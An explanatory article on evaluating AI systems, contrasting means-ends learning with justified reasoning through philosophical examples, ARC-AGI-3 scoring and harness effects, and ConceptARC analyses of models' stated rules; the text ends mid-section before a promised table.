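# Measuring general learning versus justified reasoning in AI capability evaluation

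## The two abilities and how a test could tell them apart

AI capability evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence system can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with an answer key. A program, or sometimes a person, compares the system's outputs with the key and reports the share that match. This score is enough when only matching the key matters. It can mislead people who treat it as a sign of how the system reached its answers, because there are usually several ways to reach a right answer, and some have little to do with the evidence in the problem.

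Two abilities in particular are confused in this way. *Means-ends learning* is learning from experience which actions produce which results, and using this to reach a goal. *Justified reasoning* is drawing a conclusion or choosing an action because of evidence and motives that support it, and being able to state them.

A learning thermostat has only means-ends learning. It tries starting the boiler at different times on cold mornings, records when the house reaches twenty degrees, and after a few weeks has the house warm at seven. It can't explain why it starts at 5:40, because although its track record is a ground of a sort, it can't cite that record. A tax program could instead derive every line of a return from the written rules and print the rule beside each figure. It can show grounds for everything it does, but it won't learn from a hundred rejected returns that it has been filling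 in one form wrongly.

Well-known definitions of machine intelligence sit on the means-ends side. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) discusses the one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also wrote as a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

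Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent $\pi$ does in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is that environment's weight. François Chollet's 2019 proposal emphasizes how efficiently a system learns a new skill. Neither the formula nor Chollet's proposal has a term for why the agent acted as it did, which is reasonable because both were designed to measure something else.

There is some direct evidence that the two abilities can diverge in language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested models on compiler optimization (making translated program code run better) and on tuning the settings of learning algorithms. It checked whether the models' changes helped and whether their explanations matched the resulting measurements. When models could observe little of what determined the outcome, they scored 31 points higher on success than on correct explanation.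 When they could observe a lot, they scored 30 points lower on success than on correct explanation. This is a single-author preprint covering two domains, and the confidence interval for the combined 61-point swing is 33 to 91, so the direction of the swing is more reliable than its size.

In that paper, Chacón Sartori defines an "observability gap", $1 - I(\mathcal{O};\mathcal{C})/H(\mathcal{C})$, which is the share of the uncertainty about the true causes $\mathcal{C}$ that remains after seeing the observable signals $\mathcal{O}$. When the gap is close to 1, nobody could work out the right explanation from the signals, however well they reasoned, so a test item like that can test means-ends learning but can't fairly test justification.

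### Three things that "justified" can mean

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, already have an example of this. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who sit through the same trial. Both have good evidence that the defendant is guilty, and both correctly believe he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious.

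Good grounds exist for both women, so the verdict has what philosophers call *propositional justification* for each of them. Only Miss Knowit's belief has *doxastic justification*, which means that the belief itself is well founded. The *basing relation* connects a belief to its grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. Although Turri's story doesn't include this, Miss Not could defend her verdict by reciting the fingerprints and the eyewitnesses as fluently as Miss Knowit could. So calling an AI system's conclusion "justified" can mean that good grounds for it exist, that the system holds it because of those grounds, or that the system can state them.

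(A language model need not have beliefs for any of this to apply. Chacón Sartori uses the epistemic vocabulary functionally, as a description of measurable properties of outputs, and "holding a conclusion" can simply mean giving it as the answer.)

An examiner can check whether good grounds exist without looking at the system's reasoning. The examiner lists what the system had available, such as the question, the files and its search results, and asks whether a competent reader could reach the conclusion from that material, a test both jurors pass.

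Finding out which reasons a belief is based on requires an experiment. In the account by the philosopher Kevin McCain, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is based on roughly those reasons that directly cause it and that together would sustain it without any other cause. On this kind of account, X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way, which comes close to describing an experiment. If a tester removes the fingerprints and eyewitnesses from the file, or replaces them with evidence of innocence, Miss Knowit's verdict changes and Miss Not's does not. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists a similar "dispositional" account, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person would revise or abandon the belief after losing that reason. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, and *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports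 inconsistent responses to conflicting evidence.

Editing the evidence can mislead in both directions, though. A system with two sufficient reasons will keep its answer when one of them is removed, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the system wasn't using the missing reason. The tester has to remove reasons together as well as singly. The opposite error is to assume that whatever changes an answer was a reason for it. Philosophers discuss this problem under the name "deviant causal chains". In Alvin Plantinga's example, somebody sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but is no evidence for it. Similarly, deleting a paragraph may change a model's answer just because the prompt got shorter. Reversing the evidence is a better test than deleting it, because the tester can predict which way the answer should change.

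Doxastic justification also requires more than basing a belief on good reasons. Turri describes another juror, Miss Improper, who accepts the fingerprints and other evidence as proof of guilt because she reads in the tea leaves that they prove it. If the fingerprints were removed, her verdict would presumably change, as it should, but her belief is still badly founded. Turri concludes that justification depends on how a person uses good reasons, as well as on having them and relying on them. Testing for it therefore requires someone to read the steps of the reasoning.

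The remaining test, for stating, is to ask the system for its grounds and grade the reply. It is by far the cheapest of the tests to run, but a *stated reason*, the ground a system gives, can differ from the *operative reason*, the one that moved the answer. Agreement between them is *faithfulness*, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as whether the explanation accurately reflects the process behind the prediction. A good explanation would be enough if language models fit an account Bondy mentions, on which what a person would say in defence of a belief settles what the belief rests on.

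Philosophers disagree about whether a sound argument can justify someone's belief if it isn't what convinces them. Keith Lehrer described a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent, and he recognises that it does, but only the cards convince him. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman found it intuitively wrong to call the lawyer's belief even justified. Anyone who tests a system by editing its evidence is in effect adopting Goldman's view, while anyone who grades only the written argument is adopting Lehrer's, probably without noticing.

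### Actions and motives

Much the same distinction applies to actions, though the terms differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor might do so because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

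Her speech to parliament and the policy's effect on obesity would be the same whichever reason moved her. Checking the policy against public health data shows only that there are good reasons for it, and grading the speech shows only that she can state them. To find out what moved her, someone would have to offer her a different choice, such as a tax that helps children just as much but does nothing for her husband. An evaluator can similarly test an AI agent's *stated motive*, the aim or value it claims to be acting on, by changing the incentive while keeping the stated motive the same and observing what the agent does. Donald Davidson argued that people may have many reasons for an act but act because of only one, and that only a causal reading of "because" makes sense of this, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains.

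An intervention of this kind finds causes, but a cause of a belief or choice isn't always someone's reason for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but it isn't her reason for holding them. Similarly, if a model's choice flips when a tester swaps the order of two options, the order was operative in the sense used here, but it would be odd to call it a motive.

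### Goals taken as given

Müller and Cannon (2021) draw a similar distinction that doesn't quite match this one. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they separate *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, from *general intelligence*, which can also reflect on goals and revise them. In their army example, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order and stay alive, while a general has to keep working out what the current problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

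Müller and Cannon criticize an argument that AI could end humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They claim that the first premise requires general intelligence while the second holds only for instrumental intelligence, so the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence may as well count as instrumental. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how well they serve paperclip production, so it will nearly always keep its original goal, even though it has reflected on it.

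Müller and Cannon don't discuss benchmarks, so what follows is a fairly narrow inference from their argument. A benchmark that sets a goal and scores progress towards it gives no credit for questioning the goal. In another of their examples, an adult lets a small child win at chess, which such a benchmark would score only as a loss. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system can reflect on its goals. It doesn't rule this out either, since Müller and Cannon call it plausible that general intelligence contains the instrumental kind, and they suspect a continuum between the two. Watching for a change of goal wouldn't settle the question, because an agent can reflect on its goal and keep it, as Häggström's paperclip case shows.

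The distinction between instrumental and general ability is also different from the distinction between means-ends learning and justified reasoning. A soldier who takes a longer route because a scout reported the bridge down is reasoning from evidence, even if he never questioned his orders. A commander, meanwhile, may redefine a whole campaign on a whim. A test should therefore check for justification whether the ability is instrumental or general.

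### Marking each item twice

Suppose a tester chooses a definition of justification, then marks each output on a 100-item benchmark twice, once against the answer key and once against that definition.

| | Justified | Unjustified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| **Incorrect** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The *gap among correct answers* is the share of correct answers whose justification fails the test. Here it is 36/90, or 40%. Someone with only the totals, 90 correct and 58 justified, would report a difference of 32 points. This is lower than 40% partly because it is out of 100 answers instead of 90, and partly because the 58 includes 4 wrong answers with sound grounds, which offset 4 of the 36.

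Someone can have sound grounds for a wrong answer, for example when they read the time from a stopped clock and have no sign that it has stopped. If the clock happens to show the right time, the answer counts among the 54, so even that cell includes some answers that are right by luck.

The totals can't replace the table because they only limit what it can contain. With 90 correct and 58 justified, the number that are both could be anything from 48 to 58, so the gap is between 36% and 47%. That range is tolerable only because almost everything was correct. If a system had 60 correct and 60 justified, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 67%, even though the totals are equal. Each item therefore needs both marks, preferably from the same run, since a language model may answer differently the next time. Chacón Sartori's 31 points also appear to be a difference between totals. If both rates come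 from the same attempts, at least 31% of attempts succeeded with a wrong explanation, and the true share may be higher.

Graders will also make mistakes when they mark justifications. If a grader wrongly fails one sound justification in ten and never passes an unsound one, a count of 54 means 60 were actually sound, and the gap is 33% instead of 40%.

### From a score to a claim about an ability

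*Construct validity* is the question of whether a test score supports the claim people use it to make about an ability. The distinction between performance on a task and the competence behind it raises the same question. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring the method used from a successful result is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and that passing a test can't show whether the test taker "knew the answers or just knew the answer key." He discusses Winogrande, a benchmark of sentences with ambiguous pronouns that is supposed to require common sense. When a sentence says that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, a reader works out who was afraid, but a program might get the same answer merely because "feared" appears more often near "councilmen" than near "demonstrators".

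The complaint is logically correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Most scientific evidence consists of predictions that came true, and these support an explanation when rival explanations predicted something else. A sentence in which the word association points to the wrong party would distinguish the two methods, and Roitblat asks for carefully constructed experiments of roughly this sort. So the complaint applies to benchmarks where the shortcut and the intended method give the same answers, and their number has to be checked case by case.

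An agent acts over many steps, and its *trace* records its reasoning text, tool calls and observations during a run. The trace shows what evidence the agent had fetched before it decided, which helps show whether grounds existed, but the reasoning text is still only a stated reason. A *harness* (some papers say scaffold) is the software around a model that feeds it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions. An agent's score measures the model and the harness together. If the harness keeps a running list of failed moves, for example, some of the means-ends learning happens outside the model.

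## ARC-AGI-3: learning what actions do without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. Players, whether people or AI models, have to find out what each button does and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026. It is probably the purest test of means-ends learning in wide use.

The games grew out of the definition of intelligence that Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill, on his account, is only the output of intelligence. Intelligence itself is how efficiently a system turns what it already knew and what it has practised into new skill, across some range of tasks. Without the weights and probabilities of the full version, his formula comes to roughly this:

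$$I \approx \underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\theta_T \cdot \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system reaches, and $GD_T$ is the generalization difficulty, meaning how far the task lies from anything the system has practised. $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge it started with, and $E_T$ is the experience it needed. If two programs become equally good at a game but one needed a tenth as much practice, that one counts as more intelligent. A program that plays very well after a hundred million practice games may have very little intelligence in this sense.

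*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) mentions that Chollet quantifies these terms with algorithmic information theory, roughly by the length of the shortest program that would do the task. No general method can compute those lengths, so a usable benchmark has to count something simpler, and ARC-AGI-3 counts moves.

### How a game works

The games are named with four-character codes so that their titles contain no hints. In the public game cd82, the player starts with a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions with labels such as ACTION3. Games offer at most five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, and time spent thinking is not penalised.

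In one ARC-AGI-3 game, ACTION3 turns a container and ACTION5 makes it dip or pour paint. A player can notice both effects within half a dozen moves and still not know the goal, which is to reproduce a small pattern shown in the top-left corner. To do that, the player has to turn the container to the right side before dipping, but no instructions explain this. At release, models were told in the prompt only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to submit a move.

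Players who beat a level move on to the next. The first level is a tutorial, which random key presses sometimes clear (the odds are 1 in 355 in the game ls20). Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a requirement that runs of a million random steps beat no level after the tutorial. The designers also left out letters, numerals and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries, and that some things pursue goals.

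ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person may not be able to finish them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

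### Scoring a level

The score compares the player's move count with a human one. If $h$ is the baseline, roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed the level, and $a$ is the number the AI system took, the level earns

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

and a level the system doesn't finish earns nothing. Suppose the baseline is 20 moves and a model needs 50. Its efficiency is 20/50, or 0.4, and squaring this gives 0.16, so the level earns 16%. The squaring is there to punish trial and error. A model that takes ten times as many moves as the human baseline would earn 1%.

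Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so if this was level 3, it adds 3/15 × 16%, or 3.2 points, to the score for the game. A further cap stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games. (The paper isn't quite consistent here. Its text puts the ceiling for one level at 115% while the formula gives 132%, and it assumes five levels in the formula but elsewhere says every game has at least six.)

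To save money, ARC Prize stops a model on any level after five times the median human move count, which makes very low scores easier to interpret. A model that cleared only the tutorial in every five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7%. A score under 1% therefore means the model mostly failed the tutorial levels or cleared them slowly.

### Scores from March to November 2026

Every model that ARC Prize listed at release scored under 1%. ARC Prize published later results in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the running list on its *Results* page.

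| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (revised April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | official, at release | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official at the time | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official at the time | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | not stated | 97.72% |
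| November | GPT-6.2 | not stated | 100.00% |

These are scores on the 55 "semi-private" games, which the public can't play. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches the result of its Provider Adapter run, so the other scores near 100% may well come from similar set-ups.

Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the foundation's original grid puzzles in November and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Being able to find a rule in a few static examples evidently isn't enough to work out what buttons do.

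### What the harness contributes

A language model's parameters stay fixed while it plays a game, so it can carry what it learns to the next turn only through text or stored state. The harness controls which text and state the model receives.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score led Bigio and Sanders to investigate. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes old context instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

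OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that scores on the public games aren't a valid measure of progress. But the comparison used the same model and games with two kinds of memory, so it is good evidence that memory was limiting the model's performance. ARC Prize answered that it tests every model in a standardized way, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The news site The Decoder thought the main issue was instead whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features of Claude's interface.

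By September ARC Prize was reporting scores from two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between moves and compacts long conversations. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on Standard, depending on the reasoning effort setting, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did on Standard at maximum effort. TNW also corrected its own comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

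A high score can reflect the harness rather than the model's own learning, because some harnesses contain other people's insight into the games. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games, and it took Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game while leaving it at 0.0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games and only lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts, as a human player does. The 99.9% is therefore reasonable evidence that Astra, with its ordinary memory, can learn what the actions do. The setup that produced the 62.7% also required the model to recognize in time what would matter later and write it down.

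The score is better with the adapter, but the model's reasons are harder to examine because ARC Prize can't read the state that the adapter preserves. In the Standard harness, whatever the model carries forward is at least visible as notes.

A more serious doubt is that the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves within the game, whereas the denominator of Chollet's formula includes everything a system knew or had practised beforehand. A developer could train a model on thousands of generated look-alike games, and the model would then need few moves because it had already seen most of the mechanics. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that something like this happened to the foundation's earlier benchmarks. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor gave the colour code. To guard against such training,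 ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which helps but can't reveal what a company trained on.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to Chollet's approach, that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize partly concedes this. It doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and it describes the games as deterministic, with closed-ended mechanics and goals.

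Astra still played efficiently. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even on games they could solve, but found that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as people once it has correctly worked out a game's mechanics. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, highlighted how efficiently Astra learns in a statement for OpenAI's launch post.

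### Winning on a wrong theory

A model can win a level without correctly understanding the game's mechanics. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, then checked the findings by hand.

The clearest case is Opus 4.7 in ka59, a game with two characters and two targets. The model cleared level 1 in 37 moves. According to its reasoning text, it believed that clicking teleported the active character. This was false, but level 1 could be cleared despite the mistake. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing, and the model kept clicking on targets to "fill" them until its run ended. It scored 2.04% for the game, all from level 1.

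In ar25, by contrast, Opus 4.7 saw by step 4 that two things moved as mirror images, and it used that correct reading to win level 1. In level 2 it discovered at step 227 that the mirror axis could move, but then it started inventing rules about punching holes and needing a flip. So winning a level, even for the right reason, is weak evidence of how a model will do on the next one.

The win in ka59 would count towards the gap among correct answers. ARC Prize doesn't say how many wins were like this, so the examples show that such wins happen, but not how often. The examples also rely on reasoning text, which gives only the model's stated reasons. GPT-5.5's ordinary runs returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize used a separate "analysis mode" that prompted the model to describe what it was doing.

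The design of the games limits how far a player can get with a wrong theory. Later levels reuse the earlier mechanics in harder combinations, so a player who misunderstands the click will probably get stuck eventually, as Opus 4.7 did. A model that finishes nearly every level of 55 games, in fewer moves than most people, can hardly be wrong about most of the mechanics. Astra's score is therefore unlikely to have come from lucky misreadings. This argument applies much less to scores of 2% or 5%, which come largely from early levels.

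Astra's notes suggest the same thing. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, for example writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned series of changes to two mechanisms. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had already begun translating games into algebra, including equations for reflections. Such notes look like a working model of the game. A tester could check this by changing a note, say by swapping 8 and 10, and seeing whether the next moves change to match. ARC Prize describes the notes but reports no such experiment.

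### A relation or a habit?

Psychologists had a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may have learned that pressing brings food, or it may only have formed a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as pressing produces food. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others developed two tests to distinguish the two cases.

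In *outcome devaluation*, a rat first learns to press a lever for a particular kind of pellet. Later, away from the lever, it eats those pellets and an injection makes it ill, so it comes to dislike them. The experimenter then returns it to the lever but delivers no pellets, so that it can't learn afresh from their taste. If the rat now presses less, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever brings these pellets and that the pellets are bad. Christopher Adams found in the early 1980s that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses cut back, but rats trained with 500 carried on pressing. More practice had turned knowledge into habit, which counting successful presses would not have shown.

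The other test changes the *contingency*, which is the difference an action makes to the chance of the outcome:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose the rat gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise, so $\Delta P$ is 0.05. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets in 5% of the seconds without a press. A press is still followed by a pellet as often as before, but $\Delta P$ is now zero and pressing is pointless. An animal that has learned how pressing affects pellets will slow down, while one that only repeats actions that were followed by reward has no reason to.

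ARC-AGI-3 already rules out the simplest kind of habit, a memorized sequence of keys, because each level has a new layout. It doesn't include a devaluation test or a contingency test. In a devaluation test, a model could learn cd82 and then be told that a different pattern now wins, while every button keeps its effect. A model that knows what the buttons do should start working toward the new pattern immediately. In a contingency test, the container could start turning on every move, whether or not the model presses ACTION3. A model that tracks the relation between the button and the turning should stop pressing it. In both tests, only the first few moves after the change would count, because later the model could be learning the changed game from scratch.

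One result hints that Astra would do well. Astra built a solver for a maze game in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let it write and run code. It added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what it then observed. Such a program can plan for a new target as easily as for the old one. But the code tools were part of PRO-LONG, and human testers had nothing like them.

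*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the learned relation directly. In its protocol, WorldTest, an agent explores an environment with no goal or reward, then gets tasks that depend on what it found out. The three types of task in AutumnBench, a set of grid worlds for the protocol, are filling in hidden parts of a sequence of frames, planning a route to a target state, and noticing when the rules of the world have changed. An agent that had learned only a winning routine might manage some of the planning, but it would have no basis for filling in the frames. Detecting a change of rules also closely resembles the contingency test. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, people did better than the frontier models.

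These tests get closer to measuring justification than a score does, because they give evidence about the reason that actually produced the behavior. However, rats also pass them, even though they can't state their grounds.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require a model to state its reasons. The scoring formula uses only two move counts. A model can write out its whole theory of the game in its reply, but the harness just executes the final action, and nobody grades the theory or asks which frame convinced the model. Opus 4.7's 37 moves on level 1 of ka59 would have earned the same score even if it had understood perfectly what a click did. The model doesn't need a motive of its own either. The ARC-AGI-3 paper lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, but the prompt already supplies the goal of winning, so the model only has to find out what winning consists of.

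## ConceptARC: correct grids and the rules given for them

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player's moves but not the theory behind them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models much simpler puzzles and asked for both an answer and the rule behind it, so they could count how many right answers came with a poor rule.

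The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a benchmark that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has the same format. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell tried to make their puzzles easy for people, and built each one around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks.

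Beger and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science. *Performance* is a test taker's observed behavior or results, such as a score, and *competence* is the general ability the test is supposed to measure. Someone can perform well without the competence by spotting a trick, or have the competence and still perform badly because they misread the question. They found signs of both.

### Sorting the rules

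The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the text version of the test, a grid is a matrix of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour, and in the image version it is a picture. In both versions, the model returned a rule and a finished grid in the same reply, and in some runs it could also write and run Python code. The human answers came from Moskvichev's earlier study, in which online participants saw the grids as pictures.

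Members of the research team then sorted the rules into three groups. A *correct-intended* rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the designers had in mind. A *correct-unintended* rule fits the demonstrations in some other way. An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. Sorting takes some judgment, so four annotators independently classified 192 of the rules as a check. Each pair of annotators agreed on 84.8% of them on average.

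In one task the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." o3's rule was to return the middle element of the list, which also counts as intended. Claude's rule, which gave the correct grid, was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by code number, and take the second, or the only one if there is just one.

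Some invented rows show how the two rules can coincide:

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 5 8 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 2 4 | 2 | 4 |

In the first row, 5 is the only colour that appears once. In the second, every colour appears once, and the middle one happens to have the second-lowest number. The third row has the same colours in a different order, and there the rules give different answers. Claude's rule depends on the numbers, which ConceptARC's designers meant as arbitrary labels.

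### Correct grids with text input

With text input and medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. Gemini scored 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, although Claude would have reached 72.5% if the scoring had accepted grids in the wrong format.

Beger and colleagues compared the three models' rules using runs in which the models could also use Python. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

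| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

If a correct grid counts as justified only when the rule given for it is the intended one, 27% of o3's correct grids were unjustified. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. In the runs without Python, where o3 scored 77.1%, its share was 32%.

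The human figure is less certain than the others because almost a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out gives a gap of 9%. If the people in those cases had all used unintended or incorrect rules, which seems unlikely, the gap would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. Moskvichev's study also didn't collect rules from people who got the grid wrong.

Another problem is that people saw coloured pictures, which contain no digits to put in order. People might use the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that high scores on this same digit encoding led to claims that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that they are disputing this inference.

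The wording of the rules is consistent with the results of the sorting. People more often used words like "shape", "line" and "object" in their rules, while the models more often used words like "cell", "row" and "value". The team chose the word lists after reading the rules and calls this analysis preliminary.

These figures come from a single run per task. Beger and colleagues also ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks. The overall rates were steady, but a model's rule fell in the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of tasks. Some of this variation probably comes from inconsistent sorting, given how often annotators disagreed about the same rule. The rest suggests that a model may give a good rule for a puzzle on one run and a strange one on the next, so the 27% describes o3's general tendencies better than its approach to any particular puzzle.

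### Wrong grids with image input

The models scored much lower when they were given pictures instead of digits. o3 scored 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could use Python, and neither of the other two models reached 7%.

On the image tasks, the models gave the intended rule more often than the correct grid. With Python, o3 gave the intended rule on 40.0% of these tasks, well above its score for grids. Converted to counts, it got 340 grids wrong but gave the intended rule for 94 of them. Gemini gave the intended rule on 23.5% of tasks and the correct grid on 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or mixed up colours. The annotators noted visual errors of this kind in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's.

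When the tasks switched from text to images, o3's score fell by 46 points on grids but only 17 points on intended rules. Much of what o3 lost was the ability to see and draw the grid accurately, so someone who looked only at the grids would wrongly conclude that it had lost most of its ability to find the rule.

### When several rules fit

A correct-unintended rule fits every demonstration, and the demonstrations are the only examples the puzzle provides, so the 27% is not necessarily the share of o3's correct answers that lacked justification. Claude's frequency rule is odd, but nothing in a matrix of digits shows that the digits' order is meaningless.

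Only the incorrect rules clearly conflict with the evidence. If they alone count as unjustified, the gap is 6% for o3, 8% for Gemini, 9% for Claude and 4% for people (5% if the unclassifiable rules are excluded). Most of the difference between o3 and people disappears, and Claude goes from the best of the three models to the worst. The study therefore measures closeness to human concepts more directly than justification. Beger and colleagues describe the unintended rules as a mismatch with the intended ones, not as incorrect.

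Researchers can disagree about what a puzzle's rule is. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with three-by-three grids. Each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour the whole row becomes. Researchers on two projects wrote programs to generate more examples of this puzzle. One program kept the small grids, while the other allowed wider ones and divided each row into three regions. Both programs are consistent with the original demonstrations. In *PotARCin*, models had to write the rules of such puzzles as code, and their accuracy dropped to about 3% on examples from the project that had broadened the rules.

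A rule can fit the demonstrations and still be poorly supported by them. For a shape-completion puzzle, o3 gave what amounted to a separate case for each demonstration. Such a rule is bound to fit, but it gives almost no reason to expect anything about a new grid. In another puzzle, the task was to find the bottom shape in a stack, and Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That is a much better clue, because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. Both rules count as correct-unintended.

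The study's percentages also allow a rough check of how well each kind of rule carried over to the test grid. Converted to counts, o3's text runs with Python look like this:

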